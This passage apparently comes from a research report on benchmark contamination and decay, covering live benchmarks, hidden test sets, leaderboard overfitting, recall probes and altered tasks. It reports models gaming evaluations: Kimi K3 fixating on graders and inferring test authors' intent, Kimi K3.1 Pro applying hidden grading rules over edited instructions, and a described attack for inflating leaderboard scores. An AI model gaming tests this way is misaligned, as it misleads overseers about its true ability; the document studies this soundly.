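| SWE-rebench | Bug reports and fixes in Python projects | Monthly, with larger batches since spring 2026 | 860, including 110 in the spring 2026 batch | June 2026 |
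| SWE-bench-Live | Bug reports and fixes on GitHub | Monthly | 1,890 in the 2025 paper | March 2026 |

These dates don't show that any of the benchmarks was still adding items in late 2026, so an evaluator should check the dates of a benchmark's newest items before using it.

*LiveBench* covers mathematics, reasoning, data analysis, language, coding and instruction following, with questions whose answers software can mark. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* page, the developers delay publishing the newest questions. An early title of their paper used the term "contamination-free", which became "contamination-limited" in the conference version. The later term is more accurate because the questions eventually become public and recent source material may already be in a model's training data.

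SWE-rebench comes from the cloud company Nebius. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes how software turns a bug report and the programmer's fix into a task. A language model works out how to install the project, and the software then runs the programmer's tests. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix and every test that failed passes after it. This process produced 21,336 tasks, and the first benchmark used 294 of them.

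SWE-rebench editions have varied in size and conditions. AI-Radar, a news site, counts 48 new tasks in the January 2026 edition, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7%. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the February edition removed the limit of 80 steps per task, so a model's score could change even if the tasks were equally hard. In spring, the maintainers moved to larger batches, and AI-Radar reports 110 tasks for March to May. Andriushchenko (2026) released 860 tasks, sorted by month, on 25 June as *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*.

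AI Productivity also presents SWE-rebench as evidence of contamination in other benchmarks. The top six models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but nearly 6 points apart on SWE-rebench. This is weak evidence because 6 points is only about three tasks in an edition the size of January's, and a wider spread does not show which scores are inflated.

Badertdinov and colleagues compare models on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. The 18-point difference doesn't measure score inflation, because the new tasks come from different projects and nobody checked them all by hand. They acknowledge that some of the new tasks may be unclear or unsolvable, which would lower scores.

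Two versions of the same model provide a better comparison, because a difference in difficulty between the benchmarks should affect both versions similarly. DeepSeek-V3's December 2024 version scored 35.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.9% on the fresh tasks. The March version scored 4.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 0.6 points lower on the fresh tasks. This gap of about 5 points is consistent with contamination or tuning, but variation between runs alone gives it a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and the small number of fresh tasks adds more uncertainty.

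Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft introduced SWE-bench-Live in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*. The benchmark grew from 1,319 tasks in May 2025 to 1,565 in June, according to its site (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). The conference version of the paper has 1,890 tasks from 223 projects. Activity on the benchmark's data page in March 2026 involved newer sets for other programming languages and for Windows, so it does not show that the original series was still growing.

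Even a live benchmark's answers can end up in a newer model's training data. When the SWE-bench-Live maintainers posted results for Claude 4.5 in December 2025, they warned that the model might have seen the answers, because its training data ran to July 2025.

### Putting editions on one scale

The main drawback of refreshing a benchmark is that scores from different editions cannot be compared directly until they are linked to a common scale. If an older model scores 74% on one year's exam and a newer model scores 70% on the next year's, the newer model may be weaker, or its exam may be harder.

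The AIME comparison used students' results to link the editions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead uses experts' difficulty ratings to place problems from several contests on one scale. Both methods assume that people and models find the same problems hard. Evaluators can avoid that assumption by testing the same models on each edition or including some of the same questions in each.

To compare the scores through a shared model, suppose a third model that has seen neither exam scores 60% on the first and 50% on the second. Its odds of a right answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5, on the first exam and 1 on the second, so its odds are 1.5 times as high on the first. The newer model scored 70% on the second exam, which is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 3.5, which corresponds to 78% on the first exam. The newer model is therefore probably stronger than the one that scored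 74%, despite its lower raw score.

*Beyond Benchmarks* uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to do this for many models and questions at once. The probability that model *m* answers question *q* correctly is

*p* = σ(α<sub>q</sub>(θ<sub>m</sub> − *d*<sub>q</sub>))

Here θ is the model's capability and *d* is the question's difficulty. α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. The researchers find the values that best fit all the results, then estimate how each model would have done on questions it never took. By this estimate, the best model's average across MathArena rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later.

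A link fails if the shared model has trained on the older exam. Suppose the shared model's true level is 50% on both exams, but it scored 60% on the older one because the questions had leaked. Although the exams are equally hard, the leak makes the newer one look harder, so the calculation converts the newer model's 70% to 78%. Estimates of decay will then be too low, because the link has already subtracted the shared model's inflation.

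An edition's item selection can also invalidate a link. MathArena's Apex set contains 12 contest problems that GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 each failed on all four attempts. If an evaluator used those results to link Apex to AIME, Apex would look harder than it is for other models, and their converted scores would be too high.

Leaked shared questions cause a different error. Suppose the second edition keeps 100 questions from the first and adds 200 new ones:

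| Models | 100 shared questions | 200 new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First year's models | 50% | Not tested |
| Second year's models | 67% | 50% |

The odds of a correct answer on the shared questions have doubled, from 1 to 2, so the link implies that the models have improved. It also implies that the new questions are harder, and that the first year's models would score only 33% on them. But if the shared questions have leaked, and the second year's models would otherwise have scored 50% on them, then the models have not improved and the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

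If only some shared questions have leaked, they become easier relative to the rest, so an evaluator can identify and drop them. If all have leaked to about the same degree, the evaluator can't detect the leak from the second year's results, but can run a first-year model on the new questions. A score near 50% instead of 33% would show that the shared questions had leaked.

Some benchmarks have the necessary records. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page has question-level results covering 1,734 questions and 104 models or other test-takers. LiveBench replaces all its questions over time, so distant editions share few or none, and linking them depends on models tested on both.

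### Testing models on new and old editions

To measure decay, an evaluator tests a model on an edition while it is new, and tests later models on the same edition once it is old. All the models also need to take newer editions, so that difficulty and general improvement cancel out. In this invented example, each edition appears in January and each model's training data ends in December:

| Model | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
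| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, cutoff December 2023 | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| B, cutoff December 2024 | 63% | 55% | 57% |
| C, cutoff December 2025 | 75% | 67% | 65% |

Model A has seen none of the editions, so differences between its scores reflect differences in difficulty. Model B, which may have seen the 2024 edition, scores 8 points higher on it than on the 2025 edition. Difficulty accounts for 4 of those points, leaving an inflation gap of 4 points. Model C scores 10 points higher on the 2024 edition than on the 2026 one. Difficulty accounts for 2 of those points, leaving a gap of 8, so the gap has grown by 4 points in a year.

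The growth could reflect a difference between models B and C rather than the edition's age. The 2025 edition provides a check, because it was as old at model C's cutoff as the 2024 edition was at model B's. Model C scores 2 points higher on the 2025 edition than on the 2026 edition, even though the 2025 edition is 2 points harder, so the gap is 4 points. Model B showed the same gap on the 2024 edition, which suggests that age is responsible.

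Badertdinov and colleagues carried out a small part of this design by running the same models on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025 and from March and April. GPT-4.1's score fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, while the other 12 entries rose by 0.9 points on average. The published percentages imply 117 tasks in the first set and 105 in the second, so GPT-4.1's 4.4-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points. The sets are also only a few months apart, so decay had little time to appear.

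Mathematics contests also have too few problems in each edition. The four answer-only contests in *MathArena*'s main comparison have 130 problems a year in total. For a model that solves 80% of them, the difference between its scores in two years has a margin of error of about 10 points with one run per problem, or 7 with four. Correcting for difficulty adds more error. Detecting a decay of 2 or 3 points a year would take several years, and leading models would probably saturate the contests first.

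The older models must also stay available and unchanged. For *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 short tests on leading models every day in the second half of August, and found that scores varied enough to change the rankings. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, around the time OpenAI reported changes to it. If a provider alters model A between two editions, the model's scores no longer show how the editions differ in difficulty. Running model A again on both editions at the same time avoids this, provided its training still predates them. An open model is safer, because the evaluator can keep a copy.

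The way maintainers publish an edition also affects how quickly it decays. Nebius released SWE-rebench's first 294 benchmark tasks as part of a larger dataset intended for training coding agents. A later model's advantage on those tasks would show how fast openly distributed training material loses its value as a test. A benchmark that developers try to keep out of their training data may decay more slowly.

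## Keeping part of a test hidden

Maintainers of a live benchmark have to keep adding new items and link each edition to the last. A benchmark's maintainers can avoid both jobs by writing all the items at once and publishing only some of them. The rest form a hidden test set, on which only the maintainers score models. Those items stay fresh as long as no developer sees them.

### Drawing public and hidden items from one pool

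Suppose the authors of a school arithmetic benchmark write 2,000 problems and shuffle them. They publish 1,000, lock the other 1,000 away, and score every new model on both halves. The figures in this example are invented:

| Model's training cutoff | Public half | Hidden half | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | 62% | 63% | −1 point |
| One year after release | 74% | 72% | 2 points |
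| Three years after release | 88% | 80% | 8 points |

The pre-release model does slightly worse on the public half, so the inflation gaps for the two later models are 3 and 9 points. The gap grew by 6 points in two years, a decay rate of 3 points a year.

Randomly splitting a test into a public half and a hidden half is the cleanest way to measure decay, because the halves differ in difficulty, style and number of faulty items only by chance. At 80% accuracy, the difference between the scores on the two halves has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, but much of that error cancels out of the decay rate because each half contains the same problems every year.

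Few benchmarks allow the comparison, because the authors have to set items aside before release and the maintainers then have to run every new model themselves for years. Some authors keep hidden items but make them different from the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of interactive puzzle games whose private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. This makes for a stricter test of general ability, but it also means that a lower private score is not evidence of decay.

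A competition for AI agents that manage industrial equipment had the same problem. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) rescored each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios. Average planning scores fell from 54.0 to 42.7. Some of the drop is probably because selecting each team's best public score favors lucky results. But the hidden scenarios also involved kinds of equipment that the public ones did not, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

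### How repeated scoring wears out a hidden set

A hidden set can lose validity even if no item leaks. Every score the maintainers report gives developers a little information about the hidden answers, and developers keep the changes that score well.

The simplest case is choosing the best of many equally capable models. Suppose each model would get 50% of such items right in the long run. The table shows how far the highest score would exceed 50% on average if luck affected each model's score independently.

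| Number of equal models | 100 hidden items | 1,000 hidden items | 10,000 hidden items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 19.3 points | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |

Real figures would be lower because versions of one model mostly get the same items right. The number of items matters more than the number of models.

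The risk is greater when developers use each score to design the next model. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a leaderboard of yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit many answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sheets give.

Each kept sheet matches the hidden key on slightly more than half the questions, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random sheets, the best single sheet would score about 53%, but the combined sheet would score about 61%. On any other questions, the combined sheet would still score 50% because it contains no knowledge of the subject. A developer unintentionally does something similar by trying a hundred small changes to a model, keeping those that raised the score, and combining them.

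Blum and Hardt prove that under this attack the leaderboard's error grows in proportion to √(*k* ÷ *n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of items. Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 85%, a submission that scores 85.6% would appear as 85%, so the participant learns nothing from small fluctuations. Under the Ladder, the error grows no faster than the cube root of (log *k*) ÷ *n*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.26.

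The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

### What happened in 120 competitions

Overfitting in real competitions appears much milder than the theory suggests. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, divides each test set into two parts, usually at random. Participants see their scores on one part throughout the competition, and Kaggle uses the other part only for the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

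In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between the two parts was mostly within 2 points of zero, and was negative about as often as positive. Of the five competitions with larger differences, one had a faulty split and the others had very little test data, such as 90 public items or recordings from seven people. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effect was typically below 1 point. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) concludes from this work and the ImageNet study by Recht and colleagues that overfitting "was not the main issue".

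One possible reason, which Blum and Hardt point out, is that a developer who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder's rule. Another is that questions with many possible answers limit the bias from reuse, since a random guess is rarely right. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites proofs of this. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) suggests a way to estimate overfitting without fresh items, based on how long a description an expert would need to rebuild the model if they knew the field only as it stood before the benchmark came out. A short description leaves little room for information about the test's answers.

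The Kaggle result doesn't carry over easily to hidden sets for language models, which are far smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test items, and the most popular competition they studied had nearly 500,000. The hidden sets described below have 50 to 500. The study also covers only repeated scoring. The difference between public and hidden scores also depends on how fast copies of public items spread through web crawls, which the competitions don't show.

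### ARC-AGI's private tasks

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The first version, from 2019, has 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 private ones and 100 "semi-private" ones. The organisers test commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which means sending those tasks to the companies that run the models.

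Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2024* that four competitions used the same 100 private tasks and that participants had received about 10,000 scores on them. If those scores had come from equally strong, independent models, the best score would have been about 19 points too high. The true effect must be much smaller, because the entries varied widely in strength and many built on one another, but the scores alone can't show how much smaller.

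The organisers also published scores on public and semi-private tasks for the 2024 entries that used commercial models or extra computing power:

| Entry | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akyürek's team | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1.0 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3.0 |
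| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

The organisers treat a difference of more than 10 points as overfitting, but the margin of error is about 11 points for an entry that solves half the tasks. Six of the seven differences are positive, but all seven entries faced the same tasks, and Chollet and colleagues suspect that the sets differ in difficulty. Some participants also used the public evaluation tasks for training. A survey of later work, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that scores dropped by 10 to 20% from public to private tasks, though only 13 of 66 papers reported both scores.

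ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, fixes part of this. It has 120 semi-private tasks for the running leaderboard and 120 private tasks for the final scores, so the 15,154 entries in that year's competition did not make the final set less valid. Both sets are still small, however. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports a solver that scored 76.1% on the 120 public tasks used to tune it and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The paper interprets this as a sign of limited overfitting, but the margin of error is again about 11 points.

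A hidden set that closely resembles the public one also fails to detect tuning to the benchmark. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a task. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They conclude that the model had trained on plenty of ARC data, and that this probably helps it on hidden tasks too, though they cannot estimate by how much. Hiding items doesn't prevent saturation either, as private benchmarks saturate about as fast as public ones.

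This is why the organisers made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 so different from the public ones. The difference makes public scores hard to interpret. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that agents came close to the maximum score on the 25 public games, but it has no hidden scores for comparison.

### AusClinBench, NitiBench+ and other partly hidden tests

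*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) reports a rarer kind of comparison, made in a benchmark's first months. The benchmark asks about the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. It has 30 public questions and 112 hidden ones, and Epstein tested 28 models on both between July and October 2026. On average, the models scored 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the hidden ones, and only 7 of the 28 scored higher on the public questions.

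Epstein notes that this is not a test of contamination. It is useful as a baseline at release. If models in 2028 scored 4 points higher on the public questions than on the hidden ones, the gap would have grown by about 8 points, but an evaluator without the 2026 figures would see only a 4-point gap. The published interval for the baseline, 1.5 to 6.3 points, covers variation between models but not chance in which questions became public. For a single model at 70% accuracy, that chance alone gives a margin of error of about 18 points, and averaging over 28 models removes only part of it. Most of this error would cancel in a later comparison that used the same questions, but Epstein plans to refresh them as the rules change.

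*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai legal benchmark of 1,670 items based on court decisions. Its 500-item test split is hidden and has 29 or 30 items from each of 17 areas of law. A validation split with the same structure is public. If that split also has 500 items, about 670 remain that could serve as a reserve. Comparing scores on the two splits should cancel any advantage from court decisions already in a model's training data. For right-or-wrong scores near 80%, the difference between two sets of 500 items has a margin of error of about 5 points.

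Two better-known benchmarks also hold items back. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, has a private set for periodically measuring overfitting, according to Scale Labs. FrontierMath has 350 hard mathematics problems, only 12 of them public, as Our World in Data notes. Even if those 12 were chosen at random, for a model that solves half the problems, the difference between its public and private scores would have a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points.

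A second, more useful division of FrontierMath separates the problems OpenAI can see from those it can't. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and has the statements and solutions for all but 50 of them. If OpenAI's models scored higher on those 250 problems than on the other 50, and other developers' models did not, that would suggest that OpenAI's scores are inflated. But the margin of error for one model is about 15 points, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.

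SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, takes some of its hidden tasks from private code repositories. Lower scores on these tasks than on the public ones could reflect differences between the projects as well as inflated public scores.

### A simulation of hidden benchmarks

Hidden items change what developers aim for, as well as what they can memorise. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) study this with a simulated market of six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Language models play the developers and decide each month how to divide their budgets. The researchers compare each benchmark's published score with customer satisfaction, which the simulation calculates from the true abilities of the developers' models.

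When all the benchmarks went from public to hidden, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on ten and widened on three. It widened because the hidden versions rewarded a different mix of abilities. For instance, the public version of the Clinical Reasoning benchmark mainly rewarded knowledge, while the hidden version gave more credit for reasoning. The simulated developers were better at reasoning, so their scores rose although customers were no more satisfied. When the hidden versions rewarded the same mix as the public ones, this pattern disappeared.

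The simulated results come from a model in which the researchers chose the benchmarks, the abilities and how hidden versions differ from public ones, and they state that it does not predict any real market. The simulation still gives another reason to draw the public and hidden parts at random, because a random split keeps the mix of abilities nearly the same in both.

### Objections to hidden sets

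Critics object that hidden tests let maintainers decide who gets tested. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports results only on public tasks, because the semi-private leaderboard doesn't accept arbitrary experiments. Access can also favour a funder. On the LessWrong page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians who wrote them. Maintainers can reduce these problems by publishing their access rules and withholding some items from everyone, as Epoch AI did with 50 problems.

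Outsiders also can't check hidden items for errors or see how a developer ran its own test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's own runs, and that OpenAI's results might differ from Epoch AI's because of better supporting software or more computing time. Maintainers can partly address these problems by running all the tests themselves. If they split the items randomly into public and hidden halves, outsiders can inspect the public half and use its error rate to estimate the hidden half's. Maintainers can also publish a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the hidden file, and release the items when they retire the test, as Scale AI promised to do with GSM1k.

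The hardest problem is that testing a closed model means sending the questions to its provider. The provider doesn't receive the answers, but it could store the questions and have people solve them. For AusClinBench, Epstein used a setting that forbids providers to collect data, but the route used for the last three models had no such setting. The ARC Prize competition avoids the risk by running solvers offline, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) lists the limits as four graphics processors for at most 12 hours. These conditions rule out the leading closed models.

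If hidden items leak this way, the hidden score rises too, and estimates of decay are too low. To detect this, the maintainers can keep a reserve of items from the same pool that no provider has seen. They can then run an open model offline on both the reserve and the hidden items they have already sent out. A higher score on the items already sent out would suggest that those items had leaked into the model's training data. Checking a closed model requires sending the reserve to its provider, so after one check the reserve items carry the same risk of leaking.

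## Checking for recall and altering familiar questions

Most public benchmarks have no twin set, no dated series of items and no hidden half. An evaluator who has only the public items can still test whether the model can reproduce the benchmark from memory, and whether its score falls when familiar items are changed a little. Both checks take far less work than writing a thousand fresh items, but neither measures the inflation gap directly.

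### Letting a base model write past its answer

A common recall check gives a model the first half of a test question and has it complete the rest. A correct completion is hard to interpret, because the first half may give away the second. Qin and colleagues avoid this by counting only items of which the model saw no part. Their method works on base models, which simply continue whatever text they receive:

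1. Give the model a few solved examples and one question from the benchmark's test set.
2. Turn off the signals that normally end its output, so that it keeps writing after its answer until it reaches a length limit.
3. Search the extra text for other items from the same test set.
4. Count an item only if the question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the stored answer all match word for word, ignoring capital letters and spacing.
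5. Repeat this for every question, and report the share of the test set that turned up at least once.

A base model that has just answered a question in a list will usually write another question. It will make one up if it has learned only the style of the test, but it may write the actual next question if it trained on the test file. Two results from Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base can't plausibly be coincidence. After answering one item from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the model generated 15 more in test-set order, and 14 of them matched completely. On HumanEval, it reproduced a programming problem, including the original's misspelling "examble".

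Qin and colleagues ran the probe on four base models and 20 benchmarks. For eight of the benchmarks, the table gives the share of each test set that the models reproduced.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
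| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MBPP | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The WinoGrande row is a false alarm because the benchmark consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. Given one sentence, a model can write the other without having seen it before. All four models do this at about the same rate.

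In the other rows, results vary far more by developer than the age of the benchmarks could explain. HumanEval was equally public for all four developers, yet the share their models reproduced ranges from 7% to 96%. ERNIE reproduced most of GSM8K but nothing from MATH-500, although the problems in both date from 2021. A decay rate measured on one developer's models may therefore be a poor guide to another's. The results also don't show the acceleration in leakage that the paper's title claims, because Qin and colleagues probed each base model only once and the four models come from different companies.

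A result of zero doesn't prove that the training data is clean. A model may have learned each item separately without learning which one follows it, or it may have trained on a shuffled copy. The result also depends on the length limit, which was 256 tokens (word fragments) for MMLU, enough for only a few further questions, and 4,096 for GPQA-Main. The method needs a base model, which developers of the leading closed models generally don't offer.

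Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose showing a model some examples from a dataset and measuring how its confidence on other items from that dataset changes. This check does not depend on the model reciting the data. The examples typically raise confidence if the dataset is new to the model, but may lower it if the model was trained on the dataset. The result can suggest that a model was trained on a benchmark, but does not show how many points this added to its score.

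### What the adjusted score means

To show how far a published score depends on recited items, Qin and colleagues compute what they call an Anti-Hack score:

adjusted score = correct answers to items the model did not recite ÷ all items

ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which takes it from first place among the four models to last. MiMo falls from 80.01 to 75.03, Hy3 from 79.86 to 78.55 and DeepSeek from 77.95 to 76.48. The false alarms on WinoGrande account for about half a point of each model's drop, which is more than a third of the drop for DeepSeek and Hy3.

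Treating every recited item as one the model could not have solved can badly understate its skill. For example, ERNIE recited 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems and solved the other six, so its score drops from 100% to 3.7%, the highest it could have received.

The published percentages also allow a fairer comparison, between the items ERNIE recited and the other items in the same test.

| Benchmark | Published score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on recited items | Accuracy on the others |
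| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | about 86.5% |
| MMLU | 86.9% | 80.6% | 92% | 87% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE did only about 6 points better on the problems it recited than on the rest, with a margin of error of more than 4 points. On GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, it did 26 points better. Exposure seems to help mainly on questions a model can't work out itself, as one would expect if strong reasoning hid the effect of exposure in the GSM1k study. ERNIE also scored 50% on the GPQA questions it did not recite, close to the other three models' scores of 48% to 51% on the whole test.

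If the remaining questions were clean and as hard as the recited ones, ERNIE's published GPQA score would be about 9 points too high, but neither assumption is safe. A model that trained on the test file has probably seen the other questions too, in which case 9 points is too low. The estimate could also be too high, because the matching rule requires a correct answer and so favours questions the model knows. Counting every question that ERNIE reproduced, with or without its answer, reduces the difference from 26 points to 16 and the estimated inflation from 9 points to 7. The recited questions may also be easier, and the other models' results on individual questions would show whether they are.

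The adjusted score can also be too high, since a model keeps credit for leaked questions that the probe misses. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval problems with stricter tests, and its stored solutions can differ from the originals. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the stored solution for only 6.1%, so its adjusted score stays at 78.7%. If reproducing the question alone counted as a leak, the score would fall to 1.2%.

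ERNIE's fall to last place is therefore a poor guide to its ability. On MATH-500, where the probe found no complete matches, ERNIE had the highest score of the four (74.6%). On SuperGPQA, another science test with almost no matches, it came second, one point behind Hy3.

### Grading rules that the task never states

Recall can also show up in how an agent approaches a task. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives coding agents practical command-line tasks and grades the results with tests the agents don't see. If an agent cites a rule that appears only in those tests, it may have seen them in training.

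Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in a technical report for R40 Research that Qin and colleagues describe. The model treated hidden grading rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

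Qin and colleagues repeated the test with one attempt per task and used another language model to judge whether an agent had stated a hidden rule. They also ran a version that used the opening of the model's reasoning to prompt it to list the instructions it had received.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 tasks (1.6%) |
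| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 tasks (9.1%) |

The difference in normal solving is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models were equally likely to solve questions normally, a split as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur less than 2% of the time.

The comparison is useful because the two models have much in common. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, which was released three months before it, in July 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the two share a base and that Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If the rules came from training, they probably came from this later stage. A benchmark can thus lose validity between two releases of largely the same model, without a new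 web crawl.

Another explanation is that K3.1 Pro guesses the rules rather than recalling them. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3, in 2,544 runs on biology tasks, kept referring to a "grader", even where none existed, and spent much of its effort inferring what the test's author wanted. More practice against graders could make a model better at such guesses. Guessing could also explain one of the clearest examples of apparent recall. Asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so the model could have produced them from general knowledge.

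Other evidence favours recall. K3 already focused heavily on graders, but when solving tasks normally it stated a hidden rule on only one. In a physics task, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction but left it out, despite a physical concern, because it treated its instructions as forbidding it. The task contained no such ban, yet the hidden test accepted the value K3.1 Pro submitted. A model that was only guessing would probably have followed the edited task files once they contradicted its guess.

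Newly written tasks with hidden rules would help to settle whether K3.1 Pro is recalling Terminal-Bench's rules or guessing them. If it stated the new rules as often as it states Terminal-Bench's, it would be guessing, because it could not have seen the new tasks. The new rules would need to be arbitrary, such as a particular file name, so that the model could not work them out from general knowledge.

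*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) describes a tool that searches existing coding benchmarks for such details, specifically names and file paths that a test requires but that the task neither states nor allows an agent to infer. In SWE-Milestone, 25 of 98 graded tasks had a test that depended on one. Parts of the tested software with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. An agent that supplies the missing name has very likely seen the original project's code, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) makes a similar point about underspecified tests. But that code may have been online long before the benchmark, so the right name doesn't prove that the agent saw the benchmark.

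### Changing familiar tasks

If a model relies on having seen a task, a small change to the task should hurt its score. Lo and Lo (2026) used this idea to build MaxxBench. According to Qin and colleagues, it contains altered versions of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, with changed requirements or starting code and with solutions and tests updated to match. A changed task might require lowercase file names. Lo and Lo found that many agents' scores dropped sharply.

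DeepSWE is a demanding choice for such a test, because it was new and its authors had tried to prevent contamination. AI Engineer (2026) reports that they commissioned 113 original tasks instead of collecting old fixes from public projects, whose solutions are already online. The tasks are also large, with reference solutions that add 668 lines of code on average, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. DeepSWE launched in May 2026, and Lo and Lo published MaxxBench on 20 October, so any contamination had about five months to build up.

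Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions of the 89 tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 0.89 |

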